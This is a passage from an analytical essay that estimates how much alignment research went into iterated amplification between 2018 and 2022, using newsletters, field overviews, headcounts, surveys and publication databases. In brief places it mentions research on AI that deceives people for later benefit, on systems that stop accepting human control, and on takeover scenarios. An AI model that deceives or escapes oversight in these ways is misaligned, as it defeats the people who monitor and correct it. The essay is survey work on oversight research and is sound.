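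This rise is consistent with attention moving away from amplification, but the same work can involve both language models and amplification. Researchers could use a language model in place of the people answering sub-questions, as Ought did with GPT-2, and a title about the model would not show this.

### Fewer items, chosen differently

In the *Alignment Newsletter Three Year Retrospective*, published in April 2021, Shah distinguished two kinds of summary. An "advertisement" gives the problem and the results so that readers can decide whether to open the paper. An "explanation" also gives the main ideas behind the results, so readers may not need to open it. Over time he had written fewer advertisements and more explanations, which are longer.

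He had also begun to give whole issues to a single subject. His examples were Cartesian frames (a way of dividing the world into an agent and its surroundings), a forecast of AI progress based on comparisons with biology, arguments that AI might be safe by default, and assistance games, in which an AI system helps a person whose goals it has to work out. He didn't mention amplification, but he was only giving examples.

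At the same time, Shah was summarising fewer articles per issue than two years earlier, though there was more alignment research to choose from. He thought this was mostly because his views had settled. In 2018 his opinions on alignment seemed to change every couple of months, but by 2021 he had a fairly firm framework and picked articles partly by how well they fitted it. He said that other researchers would probably have chosen quite a different set, and that the newsletter was still a pretty good overview of the field but not as good as it had been.

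Shah recruited six more contributors, bringing the total to nine besides himself. But by April 2021 over half of them had stopped writing summaries and the others wrote only occasionally, so he was still producing most of the newsletter's content.

The newsletter also came out less often. Shah published 52 issues in the first year, then went fortnightly in the summer of 2019. After the third anniversary he published only 29 in a little over 15 months. Issue 172 was titled "Sorry for the long hiatus!", and only one more followed.

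These changes could make the count fall steeply even if amplification's share stayed the same. Suppose that each of the 52 issues in the first year had ten items on technical alignment, and that 5% of those items were about amplification. That would make 26 items on amplification. If Shah later cut the number to five per issue, the last 29 issues would have 145 items, and the same 5% would be about seven, a fall of nearly three-quarters. A raw count from 2018 to 2022 is therefore almost bound to show a decline. The numbers of issues in this example are real, but the other figures are made up.

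Shah advised readers, "Don't treat it as an evaluation of people's work". He picked items partly for how useful the ideas would be to other alignment researchers, especially when choosing highlights. Steady progress on a familiar problem, such as learning from human feedback, could be very important and still not be worth reporting to them. In 2018, a single post setting out a new part of the amplification agenda could easily deserve a summary. By 2020, researchers had already explained the basic idea several times, so another round of experiments on splitting up questions could take a team months and add little that Shah's readers would need to know.

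Shah's employer may also have influenced the newsletter. He later joined DeepMind, whose researchers had proposed recursive reward modelling, and added a note that the newsletter gave his personal views. However, there are no titles on recursive reward modelling after issue 79, and one would expect more of them if working there had made him favour his colleagues' research.

### Shah's review of 2018–19

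Shah's *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review*, which he announced in issue 84, gives a better idea of how prominent amplification was at the start of 2020. It has a short version of about 1,600 words and a long one of about 8,300. In the short version, roughly 310 words (19%) are about amplification, debate, factored cognition and universality, compared with about 180 on value learning, the attempt to have AI systems work out what people want. The same four topics make up about a seventh of the long version.

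These shares are far above the 3.2% for Larks' 2019 edition under the wide count, partly because the two covered different subjects. Shah also concentrated on articles with a conceptual insight, and left out or only briefly linked to papers whose main result was a better score on some measure. This favoured amplification, which at that stage consisted largely of arguments about whether the method could work. For practical research on learning people's preferences, Shah gave a short list and noted that it left out many recent papers because the area was so large. The word counts show that amplification was prominent in the discussion Shah followed, but they are a poor estimate of how many people worked on it.

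In the long version, Shah put amplification in a section on scaling to superhuman abilities, together with debate, factored cognition and quantilization. Quantilization takes an existing way of choosing actions and picks at random from its best-scoring fraction, say the top fifth. This improves the average result, but it can also make a disaster up to five times as likely. Starting from a worst-case risk of 1%, one round raises the limit to 5%, a second to 25% and a third to 125%, at which point disaster could be certain. Amplification depends on repeating its step many times, which would not be safe with quantilization.

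Shah treated recursive reward modelling as a form of amplification, as Leike and colleagues had. He did not count debate as one, because it does not alternate between amplification and distillation. But he thought debate and amplification both aimed at the answer a huge tree of people would reach, and so would probably succeed or fail together. Under his classification, the narrow count would include recursive reward modelling but not debate. This would add issue 79 to the narrow count of titles, raising the first period's total from two to three.

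The review also raised doubts about amplification, including that it requires a particular training structure. If the best machine-learning systems turned out to need a different one, a system trained by amplification might fall behind. Shah thought developers might avoid this by training a question-answering system alongside the main one, plausibly with few extra resources.

Shah also suggested that one part of Christiano's agenda, adversarial training, could be pursued on its own. In this approach, a second system searches for situations where the first would stop accepting human control, so that developers can train the behaviour away. Shah thought that solving this problem alone would achieve much of what the full agenda promised. Researchers who followed his suggestion could have continued part of Christiano's programme under the name of adversarial training or robustness, and neither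 the narrow nor the wide count would include their work.

Shah wrote that experiments on factored cognition were getting larger and would hopefully produce some informative results in the coming year. Issue 86, whose title refers to human experiments on debate and factored cognition, came out two issues after he announced the review. None of the 87 later titles mentions factored cognition.

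## The 2022 overviews of who was working on what

Shah sent out the last issue of his newsletter in July 2022. A month later, Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland (2022), in *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, described 24 research groups and projects and gave rough staff numbers for most of them. None of the 24 had amplification as its stated approach. Ought, which had done the most to test factored cognition, had 10 employees. Three larger teams that did at least some work related to scalable oversight had 85 to 90 people in total. Nobody seems to have made a similar count in 2018, so it is unclear whether these numbers had gone up or down since then.

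### Larsen and Lifland's table

The two spent about 75 hours on the post, and Larsen wrote around 85% of the text. He did most of it during SERI MATS, a training programme that pairs new alignment researchers with experienced mentors, and he credited conversations with people he met there. The post gives the pair's own understanding of each group, without the groups' endorsement.

A table at the top lists each group's problem, current approach, number of people and usually its start date. It gives three researchers and a start date of April 2021 for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Christiano had moved from amplification to the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows. The rows cover companies, university labs and one person's summer project. Several entries have question marks, including the figure of about 35 technical staff at Anthropic.

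Larsen and Lifland expected their overview to contain mistakes and hoped readers would correct them. An employee of the Center for AI Safety prompted a partial rewrite of its section, and a comment about the Center on Long-Term Risk led them to add several of its projects. The DeepMind entry changed more. Larsen had said he didn't know much about the company's alignment work, so Shah, who worked there, replied with a list of eleven kinds of research and said the teams had no single agenda. A colleague of his estimated that the two alignment teams had 20 to 25 full-time-equivalent staff.

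Larsen and Lifland last updated the post on 9 October 2022, and none of the corrections they noted in it adds a project on amplification. Many researchers read the post, so someone would probably have mentioned a sizeable project. A small university project could more easily have gone unnoticed, because Larsen and Lifland knew little about academic alignment work and included only a few academics.

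Amplification does appear in the text as part of other plans. In a footnote, Larsen explains why he liked one company's plan to automate alignment research but disliked OpenAI's. He thought OpenAI's "recursive reward modeling / IDA type schemes" would create AI agents with goals of their own, which might seek power. Redwood Research, a non-profit, was training models never to produce certain harmful outputs, and the post suggests that "amplified humans" could help describe what counts as harmful.

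HCH, Christiano's name for the large tree of people that amplification is meant to approximate, also comes up twice. Evan Hubinger, at MIRI, wanted to check during training that a model cared only about its current step, since such a model would have no reason to deceive people now for a later benefit. One way to define this condition precisely was to require the model to take whatever action it predicted HCH would take. Lifland, who had worked at Ought, wrote that his intuition was that HCH doesn't work.

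Counting by headline approach leaves out all of this. For example, Hubinger's proposal used an idea from the amplification agenda, but he was one of 11 research staff at MIRI, whose row lists mathematical research on goals and agency.

### The people in the narrow and wide counts

Ought is the only candidate for the narrow count. The table lists its approach as supervising how a system reaches an answer, not only the outcome, and helping alignment researchers. By then it was building Elicit, an AI research assistant. Splitting up tasks for such a tool falls outside the narrow count, so on a strict reading the count is zero. Including every Ought employee makes it 10. The true figure is probably a few people, but the table doesn't show how employees divided their time.

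Lifland roughly estimated a 10% chance that process-supervised systems, which Ought was betting on, could compete with ordinary end-to-end training. If they could, he gave a 3% chance that they would be substantially better aligned while just as capable. If they were, he gave a 1% chance that Ought would either build the first general AI or strongly influence whoever did. The combined chance is 0.003%. He said this might still justify the money given the stakes, but that it didn't look like one of the most promising approaches. These are one former employee's off-the-cuff guesses, and most of the pessimism comes from the second and third steps, which would apply to many small organisations with an unusual method.

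The wide count depends on how many of the big laboratories' staff to include. OpenAI and Ought are the only two rows with scalable oversight as their sole listed problem. DeepMind's row has it as one of many, along with debate as one of several approaches. Anthropic's row doesn't mention it. The case for including Anthropic rests on its work on training language models from feedback and using them to help with alignment research, and on Samuel Bowman, who spent the 2022–23 academic year there and led the scalable oversight paper of late 2022. Including all four teams gives

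10 (Ought) + 30 (OpenAI) + 20 to 25 (DeepMind) + 35 (Anthropic) = 95 to 100 people.

To turn this into a share, the 22 rows that have a usable figure can be added up to a total of 227 to 248 people. This total leaves out staff at OpenAI and DeepMind who are not on the alignment teams, and everyone at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute except the three people in its technical group.

| Count | Teams included | People | Share of all people in the table |
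|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, lowest | None | 0 | 0% |
| Narrow, highest | Ought | 10 | 4.0–4.4% |
| Wide, strict | Ought and OpenAI | 40 | 16–18% |
| Wide, middle | The same, with DeepMind | 60–65 | 26% |
| Wide, broadest | The same, with Anthropic | 95–100 | 40–42% |

Shah and Leike treat recursive reward modelling as a form of amplification. On that view, the narrow count could also include OpenAI's 30 researchers, which would raise its upper limit from 10 people to 40. This choice of definition affects the count more than any uncertainty about how many people Ought employed.

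The wide count also overstates effort, because it includes everyone on each team. If DeepMind's researchers had divided their time equally among the eleven kinds of work on Shah's list, scalable oversight would have had the equivalent of about two researchers. The real number was probably higher, since one of the two teams was called Scalable Alignment, but it was well short of 25. At Anthropic, Larsen and Lifland described work on making language models helpful and harmless, on interpretability, and on how performance improves with scale. An interpretability specialist there counts toward the 35 just as much as someone studying oversight full time. If between a quarter and a half of all four teams' time went to scalable oversight, the wide count would fall to about 24 to 50 FTE. Those fractions are guesses, but almost any reasonable ones would give a number far below 100.

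### McAleese's count of the whole field

Stephen McAleese published a second estimate of the field's size, *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, on 28 September 2022. He aimed to count people working full time to reduce existential risk from advanced AI, in full-time equivalents. He listed organisations and estimated the number of researchers at each. Where he could, he used staff pages or asked people who worked there. Otherwise he counted people who had written safety publications or used LinkedIn's figures for the size of an organisation.

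The estimates for the technical organisations add up to 277 people, which McAleese rounded to about 300. He estimated about 100 more in governance and other non-technical work, for a total of about 400. His range for the technical researchers, 99 to 558, runs from the sum of the lower bounds to the sum of the upper bounds. The true number would be at either end only if every estimate were far off in the same direction, so the real uncertainty is narrower unless most of the estimates share the same mistake.

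Readers found errors here too. One pointed out that McAleese was counting several of the most prominent Alignment Forum authors twice, because they already worked at organisations on the list. He then looked up everyone who had written on the forum in the previous six months or so. This gave him a separate group of 80 independent researchers, students and others (range 15 to 150), which is more than a quarter of his total.

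His count, the best known of the field, doesn't list Ought, the group most closely associated with amplification, among the technical organisations, though some of its staff may be among the 80. Ought's 10 employees equal 3.6% of the total of 277, or 3.5% if they are added to the total first. Both figures are close to the 4% from Larsen and Lifland's table.

The two sources disagree much more about the large teams.

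| Team | Larsen and Lifland | McAleese | McAleese's range |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 30 | 20 | 5–50 |
| DeepMind | 20–25 | 20 | 5–60 |
| Anthropic | About 35 | 15 | 5–40 |
| All three | 85–90 | 55 | 15–150 |
| Share of all people in the source | 36–37% | 20% | |

Much of the gap comes from Anthropic. Larsen and Lifland counted its technical staff, while McAleese tried to count only its safety researchers and marked his confidence as low. Combining Larsen and Lifland's staff figures with McAleese's total would give the three teams nearly a third of the field, compared with a fifth using only McAleese's numbers. For the wide count, the choice of source therefore changes the share more than small organisations like Ought could.

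### An agenda that stands still in a growing field

McAleese also estimated how quickly the field had grown. He put the growth in the number of technical organisations at about 14% a year and in the number of researchers at about 28% a year since 2000. If an agenda keeps the same staff while the field grows at a yearly rate *g*, then after *t* years its share is

original share ÷ (1 + *g*)^*t*.

If the field grows 28% a year, it is 2.7 times as large after four years, and an agenda with a constant number of researchers keeps only 37% of its original share. Its share halves about every 2.8 years. A team of 10 in 2018 would have had to grow to 27 by 2022 to keep its share. If the field grows 14% a year, it is 1.7 times as large after four years, and the agenda with constant staffing keeps 59% of its share.

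If the field grew by 28% a year to 300 researchers in 2022, it had about 112 in 2018. A team that stayed at 10 people would have gone from 8.9% of the field to 3.3%. This is only an illustration, because nobody knows how many people worked on amplification in 2018, and 112 is an extrapolation.

McAleese had no yearly staff figures, so he estimated the growth rate by assuming that each organisation grew linearly from zero staff in the year it was founded to its size in 2022. This strong assumption rules out any organisation shrinking. The estimate also leaves out groups that had closed by 2022, so it understates staff numbers in the early years and overstates growth.

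Other estimates give roughly similar rates, though. Benjamin Todd, of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, wrote in 2022 that the number of researchers had risen from about 30 in 2017 to 100, which is 27% a year. He later told McAleese that he had made the estimate off the top of his head and missed the last year of growth, so the rate may have been higher. Todd's total for 2022 was a third of McAleese's, but that doesn't affect the calculation, because the proportion of its share that a team of constant size loses depends only on how fast the field grows.

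McAleese's update, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), estimates that there were about 600 technical researchers, double the 2022 figure of 300. That is growth of 26% a year over three years, slightly below the 28% a year that would have given 629. A group that had 10 people in both years would have fallen from 3.3% to 1.7% of the field.

The start dates in Larsen and Lifland's table also show this growth, without relying on a model. Nine of the 24 rows list work that began in 2021 or 2022, and they account for 87 to 95 people, about 38% of the table's total. Some of these people were already in the field. Christiano, for example, had worked at OpenAI. But many new researchers were joining projects that didn't exist when amplification was most prominent, so amplification's share of researchers would have fallen even if everyone working on it had stayed.

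### The missing headcount for 2018–2020

No count of the people working on amplification in 2018 or 2019 seems to exist. The earlier totals that McAleese collected are for the whole field and aren't broken down by method. They put the field at about 30 researchers in 2017, about 50 in 2020 and fewer than 100 in 2021.

The figures don't form a reliable series either. Most of the sixfold increase from 50 in 2020 to McAleese's 300 in 2022 must come from different people using different definitions, not from growth in the field. Comparing a 2018 figure for amplification, pieced together from author lists, with Ought's 10 employees in 2022 would create the same problem.

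The closest earlier overview, Neel Nanda's *My Overview of the AI Alignment Landscape* (15 December 2021), gives amplification a much more prominent place. It divides alignment research into five broad types, one of which is planning how to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) safely. Nanda describes three agendas of this type: iterated distillation and amplification, debate, and the assistance games developed by Stuart Russell at Berkeley.

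Amplification's apparent decline from one of three main agendas to a footnote in under nine months may partly reflect how differently the two overviews sort the field. Nanda organised his by the reasons for doing the research, so an influential idea could have its own entry even if few people were working on it. Larsen and Lifland sorted mostly by group, so an idea that several groups used in part would have no entry.

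Nanda's reasons for choosing the three agendas are also weak evidence of how active they were. He first called them the most prominent. After a reader objected that he had left out corrigibility, the study of AI systems that let people correct them, he changed the text to say that these were the agendas he knew best and had seen the most work on. He explained that he had included an agenda if he understood it well enough to summarise it and could connect it with at least one researcher and some concrete work. Amplification would have met that standard because of the 2018 experiment, even if all work on it had stopped afterwards.

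An unfinished longer version, *An Introduction to the AI Alignment Landscape*, explains amplification at more length than the other two agendas, but Nanda's summary names nobody working on it and gives no recent results. By contrast, his summary of interpretability names Chris Olah and describes what Olah's team had found.

The draft's table of contents lists a subsection on work in progress for assistance games and none for amplification or debate. Nanda may have had little current work to report on those two, but he abandoned the draft, so he may just not have got to planning those parts.

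Nanda also warned that people sometimes used "IDA" loosely, for a large family of methods that break a problem into parts and try to keep the system aligned at each step. Larsen's phrase "IDA type schemes" is an example. Because the term could cover so much, two well-informed people in 2021 could have given very different but correct answers about how many researchers were working on amplification.

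### The 2023 review of live agendas

In *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety*, Gavin (November 2023) tried to list every current research agenda and estimate its full-time staff. He included an agenda if he had heard of it and at least one person had recently been working on it. He complained that the field had no shared record of what researchers had abandoned or renamed, and wrote that the live agendas had "changed completely" in the five years since he entered the field. Those five years cover the whole period of amplification's supposed decline, but his remark is an impression of the field in general.

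The review has a heading for scalable oversight but none for amplification. Its two subheadings cover methods that split up tasks and methods that set systems against each other. Under the first, Gavin wrote that recursive reward modelling was "supposedly not dead" and would be one of the tools of Superalignment, OpenAI's programme for preparing to align an automated alignment researcher. The other entry named there is Elicit, which had separated from Ought and taken most of its staff. The second subheading lists DeepMind's Scalable Alignment team and a collaboration between Anthropic and New York University, whose recent papers included one on debate.

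| Term | Nanda, 2021 | Larsen and Lifland, 2022 | Gavin, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification | One of three agendas for building safe AGI | In a footnote on OpenAI | No entry; related work under task decomposition |
| Debate | One of three agendas for building safe AGI | One of DeepMind's approaches | Under adversarial methods |
| Scalable oversight | In the draft, something amplification could achieve | A problem for OpenAI, Ought and DeepMind | The heading for the whole family |

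The change in headings is consistent with people still working on the same problem but no longer calling it amplification. In 2021 Nanda treated scalable oversight as a possible result of amplification. Two years later, scalable oversight was a heading in one of the four main parts of Gavin's review, and amplification had no heading. Gavin thought the large laboratories were "betting the farm" on scalable oversight. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023), an essay arguing that too few people were working on the central problem, likewise described something in that broad category as the laboratories' best guess at a plan.

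Research on splitting up questions also continued into 2023. The output Gavin listed for Elicit that year was on "factored verification". Anthropic researchers had studied whether breaking a question into parts makes a model's written reasoning reflect more faithfully how it reached its answer. Gavin listed that work under preventing deception rather than scalable oversight, so a count of only the task decomposition entries would miss it.

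The staff estimates are least helpful for the most relevant groups. Gavin listed 30 people for Superalignment, with a question mark, and only a question mark for Elicit, the DeepMind team and the collaboration with New York University. Larsen and Lifland had also put the number of alignment researchers at OpenAI at 30 a year earlier, but the two figures count different groups, since Superalignment was a new programme and didn't include everyone at the company who worked on safety.

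We also can't use the review to calculate a share to compare with 2022. Gavin estimated that about 1,000 people were working on ordinary methods for making language models behave as their developers want, including training on human ratings. That is more than three times McAleese's count of all technical safety researchers in the previous year. The 30 people at OpenAI would be at most 3% of the field if the total included those 1,000, and their share would be several times as large if it didn't.

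## What researcher surveys and publication databases recorded

The overviews depended on one or two people deciding which groups to list and where each belonged. No survey from 2018 to 2022 seems to have asked alignment researchers directly whether they worked on amplification or how promising they thought it was. Two publication databases are more thorough than Larks' reviews, but neither has a category for amplification.

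### The surveys

Two surveys published in 2021 asked about existential risk from AI. The organisers of the first sent it to 135 safety and governance researchers in August 2020, and 75 of them (56%) replied. Respondents had to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, then say how likely each of five scenarios was to have been the cause:

- a single hostile system quickly becoming able to take over the world;
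- several systems accidentally trained to seek influence;
- systems pursuing goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about;
- a war made worse by AI;
- deliberate misuse.

A sixth option covered everything else. These questions are about what might go wrong, and a researcher working on any alignment method could hold any view on them. The survey did ask about one change of mind, and 69% of respondents said they now thought the first scenario less likely than when they entered the field. Answers to a similar question about amplification would have been good evidence on whether researchers had lost confidence in it.

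The second survey went to about 117 people in May 2021, and 44 replied (38%). The median respondent put a 20% chance on the future being drastically worse than it could have been because humanity did too little technical safety research, and a 30% chance on that happening because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended. Respondents could also give their employer and tick boxes for technical safety research and for governance or strategy. Neither survey collected more detail about people's work, so a researcher working on amplification would have ticked the same box as one working on interpretability.

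Both surveys may also have missed many relevant people. The first survey's organisers did not name OpenAI, DeepMind or Ought among the organisations they sent it to. The second survey went to OpenAI, DeepMind and people who had recently left OpenAI, but not to Ought. None of its respondents gave DeepMind as their employer.

Even if the survey had asked respondents whether they worked on amplification, 44 replies would have been too few for a precise estimate. If two had said yes, the estimated share would have been 4.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.6% to 15%. That interval includes almost every share calculated from Larks' reviews, and it is valid only if the respondents were typical of the field.

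In February and March 2022, interviewers spoke to 97 machine-learning researchers who were not alignment specialists about AI risk and their interest in alignment. On 22 March, a team at AI Safety Camp, a programme for people starting out in the field, announced a survey of people working in alignment or hoping to. *A survey of tool use and workflows in alignment research* invited "established or prospective" alignment researchers to explain how they worked and what software would help them. The team described its project as similar in motivation to Ought's Elicit. *Results from a survey on tool use and workflows in alignment* gives the purpose as deciding which tools to build before more powerful models arrived. The survey was about how people worked, and its respondents could include newcomers who had not yet chosen an agenda.

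Two years later, Berg (2024), in *Survey for alignment researchers*, announced a broader survey on behalf of the technology company AE Studio. The announcement was dated 3 February 2024, and about 125 people took part in the survey. According to AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, it covered demographics, personality traits and views on particular alignment topics. There is no earlier survey to compare any answers about amplification with.

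### Riedel and Deibel's database

Larks' reviews and the overviews of 2022 left out much of the field, which makes amplification's share hard to calculate. Riedel and Deibel (2020) tried to provide a fuller list in *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, where TAI means transformative AI, or AI that would change society profoundly. They wanted to help donors compare organisations and give other researchers a starting point for reviews. They aimed to include nearly every paper that 17 safety organisations had produced since 2016, which came to about 360 items. The first version, released in December 2020, also has about 570 other items, including older papers, blog posts and work from elsewhere, but they didn't try to make that part complete.

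Riedel and Deibel included a work only if it addressed the safety of transformative AI, was written for other researchers and met a low bar for quality. They excluded work that its authors would probably have done even without concern for the safety of transformative AI. Papers on amplification pass this test easily, because the method is meant to supervise systems more capable than people. A paper on making today's image classifiers more reliable might fail it, even if alignment researchers found it useful. The rule therefore makes amplification's share larger than it would be in a list of everything relevant to safety.

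Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, objected that the database favoured work from certain organisations. The database included a 2019 paper on robustness that had co-authors at DeepMind, but not another paper from the same year with the same first author and four times as many citations. Riedel agreed that it favoured safety organisations, especially small ones, which tended to answer emails. Riedel gave Ought as an example of a small organisation with good coverage. That should have helped the database capture amplification work, but Ought and Christiano published much of theirs as web posts.

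In a comment, Riedel said that 161 of the database's 358 web items came from three discussion forums, 106 of them from the Alignment Forum, and that the process for choosing web items had been "pretty random". A count of amplification posts in the database would therefore partly reflect which posts the compilers happened to find.

The database has only two subject categories. "Technical safety" covers the design and understanding of AI systems, and "meta safety" covers topics such as forecasting and governance. Riedel and Deibel give amplification as an example of technical safety, alongside subjects as different as robustness and decision theory, and they list finer categories as a possible improvement. Anyone can download the database and search it for amplification, but they would then have to read the results and decide which belong in the narrow or wide count, as with Larks' entries.

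Larks' 2019 edition has 21 works with a technical tag, while the database has 92 technical papers for that year. Two works on amplification would be almost 10% of the first total but only about 2% of the second. The comparison is rough because the two lists have different rules and Larks included some web posts, but it suggests that amplification looked more prominent in Larks' technical section than it was in the literature as a whole.

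The choice of total can also reverse the trend in amplification's share. Suppose three works on amplification appeared in each of 2019 and 2020, and every version of the count included all six. The totals below are Riedel and Deibel's, and the shares are calculated from the hypothetical three works per year.

| Technical safety works included | 2019 | 2020 | Share of three works, 2019 | Share of three works, 2020 |
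|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers from safety organisations | 73 | 50 | 4.1% | 6.0% |
| Papers from all organisations | 92 | 82 | 3.3% | 3.7% |
| With web content added | 125 | 161 | 2.4% | 1.9% |

With the same amount of amplification work in both years, its share rises by almost half in the first row and falls by over a fifth in the last. The last row may best reflect how amplification researchers published, but its totals are the least reliable.

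Riedel and Deibel could not explain why the number of papers from safety organisations had fallen by nearly a third in a year, though they considered the pandemic, a move towards blog posts, and papers missing from their count. New papers are harder to find because organisations take time to list them and review articles cite only what already exists. But that should have reduced the count of meta safety papers too, and it did not fall. OpenAI published fewer technical papers in 2020, but so did the Future of Humanity Institute and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, neither of which was a centre of amplification research. OpenAI's drop is therefore weak evidence that amplification was fading.

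Dates can also make old work look new. The database dates a preprint, a paper released before peer review, by when it first appeared, but changes the date if a journal or conference later publishes it. One decision theory paper had been available since at least 2017 but counted towards 2020. An amplification paper published late could likewise be counted as new work after its authors had stopped working on the topic.

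### Sorting the literature by machine

In *Researching Alignment Research*, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) used software to group the literature. Their project also came out of AI Safety Camp. They gathered articles from many sources but mainly analysed posts on the Alignment Forum and papers on the preprint server arXiv. They explain the method in a shorter account, *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI Alignment Research*.

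A language model called SPECTER turned each article's title and abstract into a list of numbers, with similar lists for articles on similar subjects. A program called UMAP then reduced these lists to positions on a map. The team grouped the articles using k-means, which divides points into a chosen number of groups, *k*, in a way that reduces the sum of the squared distances between the points and the centres of their groups. More groups always allow a smaller sum, so the team looked for the number after which adding another group helped much less, and chose five.

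To name the groups, Kirchner and colleagues skimmed the articles and looked at who had written most of them:

- *Agent alignment* is about systems that act in an environment, usually trained by reinforcement learning.
- *Alignment foundations* is about the concepts and mathematics behind the problem.
- *Tool alignment* is about systems that turn an input into an output, such as language models.
- *AI governance* is about political, economic and military questions.
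- *Value alignment* is about working out what people want and keeping AI systems from acting against it.

Amplification isn't one of the five groups, and its literature probably falls into more than one of them. Counting Christiano's articles in each group wouldn't measure that literature, because he also wrote about many other subjects, as his series on the Alignment Forum shows. The count would also leave out what Ought's researchers wrote without him.

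The wide count is no easier to find. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024), which restated the five groups, puts scalable oversight under tool alignment and reward learning under agent alignment. Recursive reward modelling could reasonably go in either group. Adversarial training, which Shah thought researchers could pursue separately from the rest of Christiano's programme, appears under both.

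The arithmetic of k-means explains why a small agenda is unlikely to get a group of its own. Splitting *n* articles off from a group of *N* reduces the sum of squared distances by

*n*(*N* − *n*)*d*² / *N*,

where *d* is the distance between the centres of the two parts. Take a group of 500 articles. Splitting it in half saves 125*d*², but splitting off ten articles on amplification saves only 9.8*d*². Those ten would have to lie about 3.6 times as far from the rest to save as much as the even split. An agenda can therefore be quite distinctive and still disappear into a larger group.

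Kirchner and colleagues also charted each group's share of the articles by year. The chart can't show whether amplification declined, because growing interest in language models could have enlarged the tool alignment group while the amplification work in it shrank. More groups might separate out the amplification work, but someone would still have to read the articles to check what each new group contained.

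The software's grouping depends less on one reader's judgment than Larks' tags do, but people still chose the articles, the number of groups and the labels. The team also warned that forum posts and papers differ in format, which affects where the software places them. Amplification research appeared in both forms, so the software could place a post and a paper about the same idea too far apart.

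Other ways of grouping papers have a similar problem. *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, grouped papers by their citations and looked for work on robustness, interpretability and reward learning. CSET said these were not the only areas of AI safety. Amplification would at best be a small part of reward learning.

### A decline caused by missing papers

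At first, Kirchner and colleagues found that the number of alignment papers on arXiv had fallen in recent years. They suspected they had missed some, because they had started with Riedel and Deibel's database and been very cautious about adding to it. To check, they trained a classifier to tell alignment papers from the other papers that alignment papers cite. They ran it on arXiv's whole artificial intelligence section and added every paper that scored above 75%, which changed the decline into a rapid rise.

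A search for amplification papers in the first version of their dataset could have found fewer from the later years for the same reason. The classifier reduces this risk but may not remove it, because it learned from papers that people had already recognised as alignment research and might be less likely to recognise later work that used different terms.

The databases also share sources with the earlier records. Riedel and Deibel drew on Larks' reviews and the spreadsheet behind Shah's newsletter, and Larks thanked them for lists of papers that the 2020 review would otherwise have missed. Kirchner and colleagues built on Riedel and Deibel's database. A decline in amplification research across all of these records would be weaker evidence than the same result from independent searches, because a paper missing from one record could easily be missing from the others.

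### Citations

Citations could show whether researchers were still discussing amplification even if few were publishing on it. Riedel and Deibel collected Google Scholar citation counts for nearly every item that had them, but warned that citations at best measure how much people discuss a paper. They added that papers on the border between safety and ordinary machine learning have wider audiences and can dominate the rankings. The 2018 amplification paper's rank would therefore depend partly on how many such papers the list includes.

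Their counts can't show a decline, because the software recorded each paper's total citations but not their dates. A total never goes down unless someone corrects it. If a paper received 40 citations in its first year, then 30, 20 and 10 in the next three, its total would rise from 40 to 100 while its yearly citations fell by three-quarters.

Yearly citation counts would be better but still hard to interpret. Researchers often cite a method as background or as an alternative to their own, so a paper on debate can add to the 2018 paper's citations without including any work on amplification. The field was also growing, so the 2018 paper's yearly citations could rise even if the same fraction of papers cited it.

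A fairer test would be to find what fraction of each year's alignment papers cite the 2018 paper, and then read the citing papers to see which belong in the narrow count. Nobody seems to have published this analysis.

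## What researchers and organisations said about continuing or leaving amplification

Ought, Christiano and OpenAI did most of the early work on amplification, and all three explained at least part of what they did next. Their explanations help show why people moved on from amplification, and whether they thought they had, which counts of papers and staff can't. Ought ran experiments with mixed results and then built a research tool. Christiano decided that the worst difficulties were elsewhere. OpenAI kept splitting up tasks but began to describe the work as recursive reward modelling.

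### Ought's switch to evaluating answers

In the second half of 2018, Ought focused its research on factored cognition (Ought 2018). Participants in its early experiments broke a task into easier ones, gave those to other people, and used the results to finish the original task. Ought later called this factored generation. In March 2019 it switched to factored evaluation, in which people divide up the work of judging existing answers. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives the example of finding the nouns in a sentence. In factored generation a participant has to list them, while in factored evaluation the participant only chooses the better of two answers, "dog" or "cat".

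Ought had several reasons for switching. Generating answers to any interesting question took extremely large trees of work. If experts or ordinary AI systems could already produce good answers, there was little point in rebuilding them from small pieces. Checking an answer is also often easier than finding it, as with a Sudoku. Finally, a demonstration shows a model what to do but doesn't measure how bad an imperfect copy is. A judge who compares two answers supplies a reward that the model can learn from.

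That last reason brought Ought closer to debate and recursive reward modelling, which also train models on rewards. In Christiano's 2018 experiment, the model instead learned to imitate the replies of the person being helped. Ought still considered evaluation a kind of factored cognition and expected finished systems to combine it with generation or use something better than either.

The first evaluation experiments were a game about album reviews from the music site Pitchfork. A judge had to decide what the reviewer thought of an album but could read at most 650 characters. Two experts had read the whole review and proposed different answers, one honest and the other meant to mislead. The judge could ask them up to six questions. Each question produced two competing answers, and another judge had to choose between them in the same way. The experts could not misquote the review, so some disputes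 could end with a passage that a judge could check.

By October 2019, Ought had not shown that this worked reliably. It had hoped players would discover good strategies by trying to win, but many of their strategies were too specific to the game's rules or to album reviews. The trees were also still too big. In an extreme case, 22 people worked on 195 assignments for more than two months without settling the original question. Ought responded by having the two experts agree on one branch to explore and concede the rest.

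That is close to what Irving and colleagues had proposed for debate, where the judge follows only the line of argument that the two sides dispute. By late 2019, Ought, the organisation most committed to testing factored cognition, was running something very like a debate. The narrow count includes Ought's game but excludes debate, even though the two kinds of experiment had become nearly the same.

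### The film-review experiment

In its next experiment, Ought (2020) dropped the game and gave participants finished arguments to check. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that they were at least 90% sure was true or at least 90% sure was false. The expert supported the claim with a small tree of subclaims and quotations, and a second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step. At least four participants then judged each step without seeing the review or the rest of the argument. Ought counted a claim as true only if every step passed.

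In *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*, Evans (2020) explained that the aim was to learn whether amplification, debate and related approaches were viable. The experiment used no machine learning and was a harder test of working without context than ordinary debate, because a debate judge usually sees the whole exchange.

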